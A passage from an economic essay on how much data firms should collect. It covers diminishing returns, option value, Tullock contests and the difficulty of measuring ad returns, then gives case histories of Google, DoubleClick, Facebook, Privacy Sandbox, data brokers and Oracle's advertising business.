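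Diminishing returns eventually outweigh the feedback loop. As the firm learns more, each new data point improves its forecasts by less, until new data only replace what goes out of date. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that accumulating data can't keep an economy growing forever unless perfect forecasts would make infinite output possible and nothing that affects production is truly unpredictable. They find neither condition plausible. They make an exception for data used in research, because each discovery can build on the last. This could matter for a company that uses its records to invent new products as well as to forecast clicks.

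Jones and Tonetti's formula puts no limit on the returns to data. They say they chose it to make the mathematics tractable, and that they suspect their main results would hold even with a limit. So their model isn't evidence that returns are unlimited.

### Data kept for later, or kept from rivals

Suppose storing a set of records that a firm doesn't use costs $1 million a year, and there is a 5% chance that the firm could earn $50 million from them with next year's model. That chance is worth $2.5 million, so the firm should keep the records for another year. Keeping them lets the firm decide again next year, which it couldn't do after deleting them. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value.

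Option value also justifies only limited stockpiling. If the chance of finding a use for the records falls below 2%, storing them costs more than they are worth, and the firm should delete them. Option value is a weaker reason to stockpile chips, because idle chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out, and a firm can usually buy chips when it needs them. A firm that expects a shortage may still want to order early.

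A firm might also want data so that its competitors don't have them. Many firms can use the same records at once, so in principle a firm could use its data and also sell copies. Jones and Tonetti assume that selling data makes a competitor more likely to replace the firm. In their model, firms that own data use all of them but may sell few. They use "hoard" to mean this refusal to sell, not collecting data that firms don't use.

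They also point out that if consumers owned the data, firms would like to pay them for exclusive access, which can make a firm buy more. Suppose a set of location records would add $5 million to a firm's profits, but the firm would lose $20 million if a rival got them instead. The firm should be willing to pay up to $25 million for exclusive rights, and up to $20 million even if it never intends to use the records. This only works when the firm can keep others out. If a dozen apps on someone's phone record their location, buying one app's records doesn't stop a competitor from buying the rest.

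### Spending to stay ahead of competitors

The analysis so far has assumed that the firm's gain from data doesn't depend on how much its rivals buy. If advertisers move their budgets to whichever platform predicts best, the gain does depend on rivals' purchases, and the most profitable amount to buy can be much larger.

Economists often model such a race as a Tullock contest, in which firms compete for a prize V and each firm's spending raises its chance of winning. If a firm spends x and each of its n−1 rivals spends y, its chance is

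$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+(n-1)y^r}$$

One can also read this as the firm's share of a market worth V. The number r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. If r is 1, the contest is a lottery in which a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If r is 2, it is four times as likely to win, and if r is 0.5, about 1.4 times. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts these contests with all-pay auctions, in which the highest spender always wins. A contest with a very large r is close to an all-pay auction.

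Each firm raises its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. For equal firms, this happens when

$$x=\frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}\,V$$

With r at 1 and a prize of $100 billion, two firms spend $25 billion each. Four firms spend $18.75 billion each, or $75 billion in total. The logarithmic firm spent $1.44 billion with the same amount at stake. Firms in the contest spend more because each gains by taking revenue from the others, even though their combined spending doesn't enlarge the market.

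The formula suggests that competition does not always lead a firm to collect more. A firm with no rivals spends nothing, since it gets the prize anyway. With one rival, it spends a quarter of the prize. As more rivals arrive, total spending keeps rising but each firm spends less, because its chance of winning gets smaller. A new competitor should therefore have the most effect on a firm that previously had none.

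The firms still don't want unlimited amounts. In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), each player's expected profit falls as r rises and reaches zero when r is n/(n−1), which is 2 for two firms and 4/3 for four. Beyond that point the formula for x no longer applies, but the firms' combined spending on average equals the prize. This limit depends on the size of the market, however. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic contest players spend the same share of the prize whatever its size. Spending would therefore double if the ad market doubled.

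Rational firms wouldn't plan to spend more in total than the prize is worth, but firms that misjudge their chances might. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies players who overestimate how much their own effort matters. Their overconfidence draws in more players and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, a further increase lowers their efforts.

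Diminishing returns to data don't necessarily keep r low. Suppose quality rises with the 0.1 power of data, so that doubling a firm's data improves its product by only 7%. If a 7% better product doubles the firm's odds against a rival, r is still 1. So r depends on how readily customers switch as well as on the learning curve. Advertisers who want to reach the users of several platforms have a reason to divide their budgets, which should make r smaller. Many would also stay where they are whatever the quality, so the prize is only the part of the market that firms can win from each other. Real spending should therefore be well below the spending in these examples, but possibly still well above what a firm would spend with no rivals.

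Farboodi and Veldkamp also model firms that use data partly to take one another's customers. These firms produce more data than is best for society, though they may still be maximising profit. In the extreme case, the losses to other firms cancel out all the gains.

### Why a firm may not find its stopping point

All of this assumes that the firm knows how much revenue another unit of data or compute adds. Advertisers face a similar problem when deciding how much to spend, and *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) found that even very large experiments often can't measure the return on ads. It analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on digital ads. The typical 95% confidence interval for the return on a campaign was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an estimated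 return of 20% might be consistent with losing a third of the money or gaining 70%.

The returns to advertising are hard to measure because purchases vary far more than ads can change them. The 2013 working version of *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* describes a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents a person. The average person spent $7 at the shop during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, since most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. For a 25% return, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents a person. An experiment on 2 million people would usually detect that such ads had some effect, but one on 200,000 people would miss it about three times in four.

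An advertiser can know that ads had some effect without knowing whether they were worth the money. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The typical retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

Finding the best level of spending is harder still. As Lewis and Rao explain, a campaign can make money overall while the last dollars spent on it lose money. To check for this, the advertiser has to compare two levels of spending. Comparing 14 cents a person with 28 is little help in judging whether 15 cents would be better than 14. But bringing the two levels closer together shrinks the difference in sales without reducing the noise, so halving the gap roughly doubles the uncertainty about the return on the extra spending.

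An ad platform deciding whether to buy more data can run tests on many more people than these advertisers can, and it sees every click. But the effect of a little more data is also tiny, and a change in clicks may not show what advertisers will pay in the long run. If advertisers can't tell how well their ads work, they can't easily tell what better targeting is worth to them either.

Mistakes near the stopping point also cost little, which makes them hard to notice. If the firm on the logarithmic curve spends twice the best amount, it pays an extra $1.44 billion and gains $1 billion, for a net loss of $0.44 billion, or 0.44% of the revenue at stake. If it spends half the best amount, it loses about $0.28 billion. A company could spend twice the best amount for years and only slightly reduce its profit margin.

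Noise could lead firms to buy too little as easily as too much, but it leaves room for other influences. Lewis and Rao report that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, which they attribute to the lack of clear feedback. Where managers can't measure the return, Fourcade and Healy's pressure to copy other organisations, or the belief in the industry's own sales pitch that Doctorow describes, could determine how much firms buy without any manager knowingly giving up profit.

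### Forces that reduce demand

Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a formula for how fast old data lose their value as the world changes:

$$\text{depreciation rate}=1-\frac{1}{\rho^2+\sigma^2\Omega}$$

Here Ω is the precision of the firm's forecasts (the inverse of their expected squared error), σ² measures how much what it forecasts changes at random each period, and ρ measures how much of the present state carries over to the next period. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1. If it learns nothing new, a firm with a precision of 1 loses 9% of it in one period, a firm with a precision of 10 loses half, and a firm with a precision of 100 loses 91%. The share lost rises with precision because knowing exactly what people wanted last month doesn't help the firm predict what has changed since then. In this example, a firm that has only old records cannot have a precision above 10 for the next period, however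 many records it has.

Data becomes less useful for forecasting as it ages. This weakens the case for a very large archive, but it also means that the firm must keep buying new data just to keep its forecasts as good as they are. How quickly it needs new data depends on the subject. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect data about where people live or what they like to stay useful longer than data about stock market orders.

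Storage and legal risk raise p, even for records the firm gets for free. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) describe liability rules as a way to price legal risk. Chinese law allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, and in 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion. For a firm with a turnover of $100 billion, a 1% yearly chance of the maximum fine costs $50 million a year on average.

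A penalty of this kind mainly affects whether a firm collects a type of data at all. If precise location records bring the risk of a fine, the firm should give them up if they add only $30 million a year but keep them if they add $200 million. If it keeps them, the risk gives it little reason to collect fewer, unless a larger collection makes the fine more likely or more severe. Storage costs and damages for each person affected rise with every record, so they do reduce how much the firm collects.

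No amount of data removes all the error. Someone who has clicked on a hundred ads for boots may ignore the next one because the doorbell rings. The loss that data can't remove is the same whatever the firm buys, so it doesn't change the best quantity on the exponential or power-law curve. But it means a logarithmic curve can't continue forever. Suppose bad predictions lose the firm 20% of V, and 15% of V is unavoidable. The firm can recover only the other 5%, which takes five doublings at 1% of V per doubling. The growing firm that wanted 128 times as much compute after ten years would reach this point in about seven. After that, it wouldn't want more even if the price kept falling, unless it found something new to predict.

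## Case histories from behavioural advertising

These calculations show how much data a firm should want if it knows what the data are worth. The best clues to how managers decide in practice come from cases where a company started or stopped using a kind of data. Usually something else had just changed, such as the company's finances, a rival's product or a regulator's attention, and the order of events helps to show what influenced the decision.

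Case histories are weaker evidence than experiments because they lack a comparison firm. Nobody can observe a Google that kept its search records separate from its ads, so we don't know exactly how much revenue the records added. The known cases are also a biased sample. A company that starts tracking people attracts journalists and lawsuits, which leave documents behind, but a manager who turns down a set of records because it costs too much rarely leaves anything outsiders can find. The fact that there are more famous cases of expansion than of restraint is therefore weak evidence that companies rarely hold back.

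### Google's search logs

Each Google search left a record of the words typed, their spelling and phrasing, the user's location and the results clicked. According to Zuboff's chapter *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2019), Google at first stored these records haphazardly and ignored them. Its engineers later realised the records could help them improve the search results and build extra tools such as a spell checker.

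None of this earned much money. Google's income came mainly from portals such as Yahoo! that paid to license its search engine, plus a little from ads matched to the words in a search. Only seven people worked on AdWords, its ad product. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had written in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers.

After the dot-com crash of April 2000, some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, and late that year the founders told the AdWords team to find ways to make more money. A rival, Overture, was already auctioning high places in its search listings to advertisers. Google improved on Overture's auction by multiplying each bid by the estimated chance of a click, as in the pizza example. It could estimate that chance because it had kept records of what people searched for and clicked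 on.

Google's revenue reached $86 million in 2001, more than five times the figure for 2000, and the company made its first profit. Revenue then rose to $347 million in 2002, $1.5 billion in 2003 and $3.5 billion in 2004.

Zuboff credits this growth to behavioural data, but in the same years Google also switched from charging for views to charging for clicks, began to run auctions, and handled a fast-growing number of searches. The click forecasts also depended heavily on the query itself. One executive told an interviewer that they needed all the information Google had "about the query right then", which is closer to contextual than to behavioural advertising. AdSense, which placed Google's ads on other companies' websites, chose them by analysing the content of each page, and by 2004 it was bringing in a million dollars a day.

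The best evidence that Google wanted to know more about individuals is a patent application from 2003. Three Google computer scientists described how to build a profile of each user from the websites they visited, the ads they had seen and other records, and how to infer facts that people had chosen not to provide. But Google's revenue had already quadrupled in 2002, and a patent application doesn't show that the company did what it describes.

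The need for revenue explains the timing well, since Google had held the logs for years and used them for advertising only when its investors lost patience. Competition provided the method. Cheap storage also mattered, because a company that deleted every record it had no current use for would have had no old clicks to learn from. Keeping records that might be useful later proved very profitable for Google, and other managers could easily have concluded that they should keep everything.

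The founders' habits may also have contributed. Zuboff cites Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, who recalled that Page and Brin insisted on aggressively gathering and keeping data. Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". The same records improved both the search engine and the ads, so it is hard to tell which he was protecting.

### DoubleClick's purchase of Abacus

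DoubleClick, a New York advertising company, tried to add a new kind of data and failed. It placed ads on thousands of other companies' websites and recognised people across those sites by storing cookies, which are small text files, in their browsers. EPIC (2000), a privacy group that campaigned against the company, estimated that DoubleClick had collected about 100 million profiles of internet users in four years. The profiles carried identification numbers instead of names.

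In November 1999 DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, whose records identified people by name. Abacus collected purchase records from mail-order companies and predicted who would respond to a catalogue. It had stored more than 2.4 billion purchases from 1,100 catalogues, according to InternetNews' *Privacy Groups Troubled By DoubleClick-Abacus Deal*. These covered 88 million households over five years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' case *DoubleClick and Internet Privacy*. DoubleClick planned to link Abacus's database to its own, so that it could choose web ads for people partly from what they had bought by post. Zuboff calls this search for more varied data economies of scope.

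The plan lasted only a few months. *USA Today* reported it in February 2000, and EPIC complained to the FTC. *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (Parker, 2000) counted six lawsuits by early March, as well as inquiries by the FTC and two state attorneys general. Among DoubleClick's business partners, the search engine AltaVista decided that users would have to opt in before anyone tracked them on its site, and the delivery company Kozmo.com was reportedly trying to end its contract early. On 2 March DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, called the plan a mistake and promised not to link names to browsing records until government and industry agreed on privacy standards.

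Parker suggests that the partners may have prompted this decision. That seems plausible, because DoubleClick could only track people on websites whose owners allowed it. If enough owners had left, DoubleClick would have lost browsing records and places to show ads, which could easily have been worth more than the names.

DoubleClick's retreat was also conditional. The FTC closed its inquiry in January 2001. KDnuggets' *FTC Drops Investigation of DoubleClick* (2001) quotes a letter in which FTC staff wrote that DoubleClick apparently never combined the Abacus identities with browsing records. According to Chief Marketer's *An Urge to Merge*, DoubleClick then resumed considering how to combine them and hoped to have a procedure within months.

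Instead, DoubleClick cut back further, and at the end of 2001 it stopped selling ads based on profiles, including those without names. InternetNews' *DoubleClick Exits Profile-Based Targeting* (2002) reports that it still used cookies for simpler purposes, such as choosing ads by location or browser type. In ClickZ's *DoubleClick Exits Profile-Based Targeting*, a DoubleClick sales director says it was a bad time to charge high prices for ads. ClickZ adds that capturing and storing the profiles was expensive, and that DoubleClick had committed to making a profit in 2002. A columnist in MediaPost's *Not The Last Word On Profile-Based Targeting* (2002) concluded that for many websites, profiles might not add enough value to cover the cost of targeting.

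DoubleClick's decision is good evidence against the idea that a company paid for its predictions always wants more data at the going price. The company already had the profiles and the software, and it still stopped using them when they earned too little. But online advertising was in a deep slump, and DoubleClick had cut the staff of its media business by about half. The decision is therefore consistent with a demand for data that is finite but growing, in which case a company would return to profiles once the ad market recovered and storage became cheaper.

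Abacus kept selling its predictions to mail-order companies. DoubleClick's *2001 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2002) reports revenue of $81.3 million for the unit that contained Abacus, up 12.4% in a year, but that unit also included a research business that DoubleClick had expanded by acquisition. UPI (2006) reported that DoubleClick had paid $1.7 billion for Abacus and was selling it for $435 million. The loss is weak evidence of the data's value, because DoubleClick bought Abacus near the top of the dot-com boom.

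### Google joins its own records

When Google bought DoubleClick in 2007, Brin said that privacy would be the company's first priority when designing new kinds of ads. For nearly a decade, Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records apart from the names and other details in people's Google accounts. In 2012 it changed its privacy policy so that its own services, such as Gmail and search, could share data about a user. The change still excluded DoubleClick, whose trackers were on half of the million most popular websites.

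ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found that Google had dropped this separation in the summer of 2016. Google had replaced the promise in its privacy policy with a statement that it might combine browsing records with account data. The change applied by default to new accounts, and Google asked existing users to opt in. A spokeswoman said the company was adapting to smartphones, because people now used Google on many devices.

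That explanation reflects a real commercial problem. A cookie identifies a browser, so someone who sees an ad on a phone and buys the shoes on a laptop looks like two people. If that person is logged in to Google on both, Google can use the account to connect the ad to the sale. Google could get more value from its browsing records this way without collecting any new ones. It was already storing both sets of data, so cheap storage doesn't explain the change.

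Competition fits the timing better. Two years earlier, Facebook had announced that it would track its users by name on other websites, and data brokers were linking their mailing lists to online shoppers. Google kept the databases apart until its rivals had joined theirs. But this is evidence from one firm and one date, and the spread of smartphones would have given Google a reason to join the databases even without Facebook.

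DoubleClick's plan caused a public scandal within weeks in 2000, while ProPublica found that Google's change in 2016 had received little scrutiny. The *New York Times* and *Wired* had both described it as giving people new controls over their ads. If managers consider public anger when deciding whether to acquire more data, it would have deterred them much less in 2016 than in 2000.

Google's revenue kept growing after both changes, as it had before them, so the totals don't show how much the merged records added.

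### Facebook's tracking on other sites

Facebook also needed to make money from a free service. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had ruled out charging users because he wanted everyone in the world to join. In November 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, an ad product that took records of people's transactions on partner websites and showed them to all their Facebook friends. Zuboff writes that it did this without asking people to opt in, and even when they weren't logged in to Facebook. The outcry was immediate, and within a month Zuckerberg apologised and let people switch Beacon off. Facebook closed it in 2009 as part of settling a lawsuit.

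Beacon's data collection was very visible because people's purchases appeared on their friends' screens. Facebook's later methods gathered similar offsite data without displaying them. When a website includes Facebook's Like button, the visitor's browser fetches the button from Facebook, which can then tell that a logged-in user has opened the page. ProPublica notes that this works even if the user never clicks the button. The Facebook pixel, which is code that advertisers put on their own websites, reports visits and purchases to Facebook so that advertisers can check whether people who saw an ad later bought something.

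The later products also gave website owners a stronger reason to take part. A newspaper that added the Like button got readers when people shared its articles, and a shop that installed the pixel could measure its ads. Facebook provided these services, rather than cash, in exchange for the data. As in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the people whose data was exchanged had little say over the terms. Facebook could therefore get offsite data from a huge number of websites even if each record was worth little.

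It is hard to work out how much revenue this added, because Facebook also gained more than a billion users and began to put ads in people's phone feeds between the launch of Beacon and the 2014 announcement. Experiments that switch off offsite data, described in a later section, are a better guide.

### Data that companies gave up

In 2007 Google said it would start anonymising its search logs after 18 months, and a year later it cut the limit to nine months for IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. In 2017 it stopped scanning Gmail messages to personalise ads. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop letting advertisers choose their audience from categories supplied by data brokers.

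The companies had close substitutes for what they gave up. Google kept users' recent searches, and old ones lose value as people's interests change. It still personalised Gmail ads using other information from people's accounts. Facebook still had its own offsite data, and advertisers could still upload customer lists. These decisions therefore probably cost little revenue, and they are consistent with a firm deciding that one kind of record is no longer worth the trouble it causes.

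In each case the trouble had recently become more obvious. European privacy regulators were pressing Google about its logs in 2007. Facebook acted during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Google said it stopped scanning Gmail for ads because the paid version for businesses already worked without it. Business customers who confused the two versions might have refused to buy, so scanning could have lost Google more in subscriptions than it earned in advertising. Morozov would expect this, because he argues that companies want less data when something else pays better.

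Competition can also lead companies to loosen their limits on keeping data. In 2008, Yahoo went further than Google by cutting the time it kept search logs to 90 days. In 2011, when it was losing ground to Google, it raised the limit to 18 months.

### The plan to end third-party cookies

Google's most ambitious plan to reduce tracking was to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, its web browser. If a news site contains an ad from another company, that company can store its own cookie in the reader's browser and recognise the same browser on other sites that carry its ads. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let advertisers do without these cookies, and it later said it would remove the cookies within two years.

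One of the tools, called Topics, had the browser work out a few of a person's interests from their recent browsing history and give advertisers only those. Another, Protected Audience, ran part of the ad auction inside the browser, so that a shop could advertise to its past visitors without tracking them across the web. Google had already abandoned an earlier version of Topics after campaigners said it would make discrimination worse.

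The loss of data from removing third-party cookies would have fallen mainly on Google's competitors. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was concerned that rival ad companies depended on these cookies to recognise people, whereas Google would still be able to track users in other ways. Removing the cookies could therefore have moved advertising money to Google. In 2022 Google made legally binding commitments, including one to limit its use of data in its own ad business once the cookies were gone (CMA, 2025).

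Google kept postponing the removal. Fortune (2024) reports that in 2022 Google moved the date to the second half of 2024, and in April 2024 to early 2025. In July 2024 it gave up on removing the cookies and said it would ask Chrome's users to choose. In April 2025 it dropped that plan too and left the option in Chrome's settings. Chavez (2025) wrote in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that Google made this decision because publishers, developers, regulators and the ad industry disagreed about the cookies, and because technology and regulation had changed a great deal since 2019.

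Other explanations are at least as convincing. The CMA concluded from tests that websites would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies. Google sells ads on many of those websites, so it would have shared the loss. Its commitments to the CMA may also have made the plan less attractive by limiting how far it could exploit the advantage of having its own data. PPC Land points out that the April 2025 decision came five days after Google lost a US monopoly case over its advertising technology. An executive at the ad company Captify told Marketing Dive that if a court forced Google to sell Chrome, Google would need cookies like everyone else. This is an outsider's speculation, but it would be a sensible reason to keep cookies.

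In October 2025 Google retired most of the tools. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) cited low adoption and industry feedback on the tools' expected value. The CMA released Google from its commitments on the same day, although all fifteen organisations that responded to its consultation had objected.

Measurements support Google's claim about adoption. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and recorded which tools they used. Most of the tools were used by only a few companies, and that use was already falling before Google's announcement. The exception was a cookie that works only within one website, which half of the sites used and Google has kept. But 75% of sites still used ordinary third-party cookies. An advertiser has little reason to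 switch to a less profitable tool while the old one still works. Google scheduled the retired tools for removal from Chrome in July 2026, and third-party cookies remain.

The episode is therefore poor evidence of either restraint or an unlimited desire for data. A company that wants to predict better than its rivals can gain by reducing the data available to everyone, if it keeps enough of its own. One might expect both the plan and its reversal from a company protecting its ad revenue as circumstances changed.

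Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked third-party cookies by default, and Apple also required iPhone apps to get users' permission before tracking them. Neither company ran a large business selling ads on other people's websites, so blocking cookies cost them much less than it would have cost Google. This supports the view that the source of a company's revenue affects how much tracking it allows, but the comparison is rough because both companies also used privacy to distinguish their products from Google's.

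### Evidence of stockpiling

Most of these cases concern data that companies planned to use. The most detailed official evidence about data without a clear use is the FTC staff report *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), which covers nine social media and video services. In December 2020, the FTC asked companies including Facebook, YouTube, Amazon and Reddit what data they collected, why, and how long they kept it.

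All nine said they tried to limit the data they held. In practice, some kept certain records for a fixed period, some until a user deleted them, and some for as long as there was a "business purpose". The staff objected that a company could use this last rule to keep data forever, since the companies didn't make clear what counted as a business purpose. Most didn't automatically delete inactive accounts, and the few that did generally waited between four and twelve months. Some companies removed names or other identifying details from data they no longer needed instead of deleting it. A few said they kept some data for research and development, which is to say, fairly openly, that they kept it because it might be useful later.

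Many of the companies also failed to give the FTC a full list of the data they collected. If they didn't know what they had, nobody there could have been weighing the benefit of each kind of record against its cost. In that case, engineers would have kept data by default because storage was cheap, as Doctorow suggests, or managers would have collected it because everyone else did. But the companies may have known and been reluctant to tell a regulator. Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, complained in the preface of stonewalling and partial answers, and his staff were unsure whether many of the companies were unable or unwilling to describe their data.

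At Facebook, the problem seems to have been at least partly inability. In 2021 its own privacy engineers warned, in an internal document that later leaked, that the company couldn't adequately control or explain how its systems used data. The warning is evidence of poor record-keeping, but it doesn't establish that the data were useless, because a model may have been trained on records that no employee could list. Even old clicks from an abandoned account could serve as training examples. The FTC's report doesn't cover which records the companies' models and staff had used, so it can't establish whether the companies were stockpiling data.

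DoubleClick is a small example of a company that said it turned data away. In 2000 a security consultant found that Intuit's Quicken website was accidentally sending DoubleClick details, such as income and debt, that people had typed into a mortgage calculator and a credit form. A DoubleClick executive told Parker that the company didn't capture this information and was writing to its customers to warn them. DoubleClick was facing six lawsuits, so he had good reason to say this, but it would also have been sensible for the company to refuse data that could have led to another.

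The FTC's staff found clearer differences among the nine companies. They wrote in a footnote that some "truly appeared to limit their data collection" to what they needed to run the service, while others seemed willing to collect anything for which they could claim a business need. They didn't name the companies in either group, which makes the difference hard to interpret, because the nine relied on advertising to different extents and at least one told the FTC that it had no digital ad business. If the restrained companies sold few ads, the contrast would support the view that ad revenue drives collection. If they sold as many ads as the others, companies with the same goal were making very different choices about data, and habits or competition would have to explain more of the accumulation.

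## Case histories from data brokers

Abacus, the catalogue database that DoubleClick bought and later sold at a loss, was part of the older data brokerage trade. A data broker has to find a customer for a record at a stated price, whereas Google can profit from a record without anyone learning what it is worth. Brokers are therefore a fairly direct test of whether companies keep accumulating data after buyers lose interest.

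### From credit files to online exchanges

Data brokerage grew out of lists of people who paid their bills. In 1899 two brothers in Atlanta, Cator and Guy Woolford, started the Retail Credit Company, which asked shopkeepers about their customers and sold the answers to other shopkeepers. It later became Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus. Mailing-list companies rented names to advertisers by the thousand, usually for one mailing, and planted a few decoy addresses to catch anyone who used a list twice.

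The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricted who could see a credit file and let people dispute errors in it. These rules mostly didn't cover data sold only for marketing. Acxiom, which became the best-known marketing broker, started in Arkansas in 1969 by turning phone books into mailing lists for Democratic candidates. By 2012, according to the *New York Times*, it held about 1,500 pieces of information on each of some 500 million people.

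Exchanges such as BlueKai brought the trade online in the late 2000s. When someone searched a travel site for flights to Rome, the site could let BlueKai record the search in a cookie, and an airline could then pay to show that person ads on other sites. The airline usually bought a segment, a ready-made group such as "interested in travel" or "men aged 25 to 54", without learning anyone's name.

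The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers, including Acxiom and Datalogix, a company that collected records of shop purchases. One of the nine had 3,000 segments covering nearly every American consumer, and another was adding three billion records a month. EPIC's *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) took this as evidence of "unbounded collection". But the nine companies together earned only about $426 million in 2012 from the products the FTC examined, or less than $1.50 per American.

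### How a broker earns money

A single record is cheap. In 2013 the *Financial Times* found that brokers charged about 50 cents per thousand people for basic facts such as age and sex, and $2.11 per thousand for people shopping for a car. Lists of people with a particular illness cost much more, up to 26 cents a person. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought named records of US military personnel for as little as 12 cents each. Online, the advertiser normally pays a fee each time it uses an audience segment to place an ad. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) collects six industry estimates of this fee, which range from $0.43 to $2.38 per thousand ads and average $1.33.

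Brokers can make money at these prices because they can sell the same record many times. Suppose it costs a broker 2 cents a year to collect one person's details and keep them up to date. At $1.33 per thousand ads, the broker breaks even once one or more advertisers have used the record for a total of 15 ads, and further sales are nearly all profit.

Wide coverage also makes the whole database easier to sell. A retailer might send a broker a list of a million customers and ask which of them have children. If the retailer pays 2 cents for each answer, a broker that covers 90% of the population earns $18,000 and one that covers 45% earns half as much. The retailer may not bother with the smaller broker. Coverage matters even more for rare groups, such as people about to buy a boat, because a broker needs records on a great many people to find a useful number of them.

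This gives a broker a reason to add people whose records are worth very little, but the number of people is limited. A broker that already covers nearly every American can grow only by moving abroad, learning new facts about the same people, or refreshing old facts before they go out of date. Each option has its own cost, and the broker should stop when it expects the added sales to fall short of that cost.

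A broker also has less reason than Google to care about accuracy. When Google misjudges who will click, it loses revenue. A broker collects its fee even if an ad meant for men reaches a woman. A segment of two million browsers labeled male, with a third labeled correctly, could earn twice as much as a segment of one million with half labeled correctly. Customers who notice the errors will leave, but few can check.

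### How often the segments were right

Neumann and colleagues ran three field tests of 19 data brokers and six ad-buying platforms. In early 2016 they asked each platform to show 100,000 charity ads to Australian men aged 25 to 54, using any brokers and websites it chose. The research company Nielsen then used its own panel and Facebook data to estimate who had seen the ads. On average, 59% of the ads reached the target group, with a range from 40% to 72%. Ads shown at random would have reached that group about 26.5% of the time, so the platforms did a little over twice as well as chance.

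The other two tests did not involve the platforms. Neumann and colleagues matched the brokers' cookies over four weeks to members of a survey panel who had stated their age, sex and interests. They then counted how many of the people a broker had placed in a segment belonged there.

| Segment | Average share correct | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
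| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

An advertiser targeting men would on average have done better by guessing. One cause seems to be that families share computers. The brokers were correct about 51% of the time in households without children and 37% in households with them. The best broker was right about men aged 25 to 54 in 42% of cases and the worst in 12%, but an advertiser would have needed a test like this one to know which broker to choose.

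The figures for chance are the weakest part of the study, because they describe the general population rather than the panel. If more women than men had joined the panel, random guessing would also have found fewer than 50% men, and the brokers' 42% would look better. The travel figure probably makes the brokers look better than they were. Neumann and colleagues counted people as interested in travel if they had ever said they wanted to take a trip, but used the share of Australians with passports as the figure for chance. The brokers' apparent advantage there could come largely from the looser definition.

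More accurate targeting is worth paying for only if it costs less than it saves on ads. A thousand ordinary banner ads cost $1.67 without purchased data and $4.20 with the data and the software and services needed to use it. The data fee alone was almost as much as the website received for the space. At the accuracy the platforms achieved, the advertiser paid 0.71 cents to reach each man in the right age group with targeting and 0.63 cents without it. Video ads cost more, so the same data fee mattered less, and targeting cut the cost of reaching each man from 4.5 cents to 3.2 cents.

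Even this comparison may overstate the accuracy of the brokers' data, because the platforms also chose the websites, and a platform can find men by placing ads on football sites. The brokers' own labels did no better than chance for the same group, although the two tests used different samples, so their results can't simply be subtracted. The study also measured the accuracy of labels, not sales, and an advertiser might profit from a segment that is wrong about age but includes many people who buy razors.

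Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that there are substitutes for brokers' data. Neumann and Tucker, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, found that publishers' own demographic data, or just the content of the page, worked better than brokers' segments for reaching people who make decisions about their employers' computer systems. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, found that 15 brokers had fuller and more accurate profiles of well-off people than of poor people, who tend to spend less time online and own fewer devices. The 3,000 segments for nearly every American therefore probably contained much less information about some Americans than about others.

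Advertisers spent an estimated $19.2 billion a year on third-party data and related services in the United States, according to trade figures that Neumann and colleagues cite. Lewis and Rao's experiments showed that most advertisers can't measure the return on a whole campaign, let alone on the data behind it. A broker can therefore keep growing for years by selling data that don't pay for themselves, as long as its customers don't find out.

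### Oracle's advertising business

Oracle, which mainly sold database software, made the largest known attempt to enter this market through acquisitions. In 2014 it bought BlueKai and Datalogix. In 2016 it added AddThis, whose sharing buttons recorded visits to other companies' websites, and Crosswise, which worked out which phones and laptops belonged to the same person. It then bought two companies whose services depended less on personal data. Moat, bought in 2017, measured whether people could see an ad, and Grapeshot, bought in 2018, matched ads to the content of web pages. According to Marketing Dive, Oracle paid $1.2 billion for Datalogix, $850 million for Moat and $200 million for AddThis.

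This was a search for economies of scope in Zuboff's sense, since Oracle could now connect what people read online with what they bought in shops. The strategy seemed to work early on. In Digiday's *The rise, stall and fall of Oracle’s advertising business*, a media buyer called BlueKai "ubiquitous" and said the Datalogix team were among the first people you would call.

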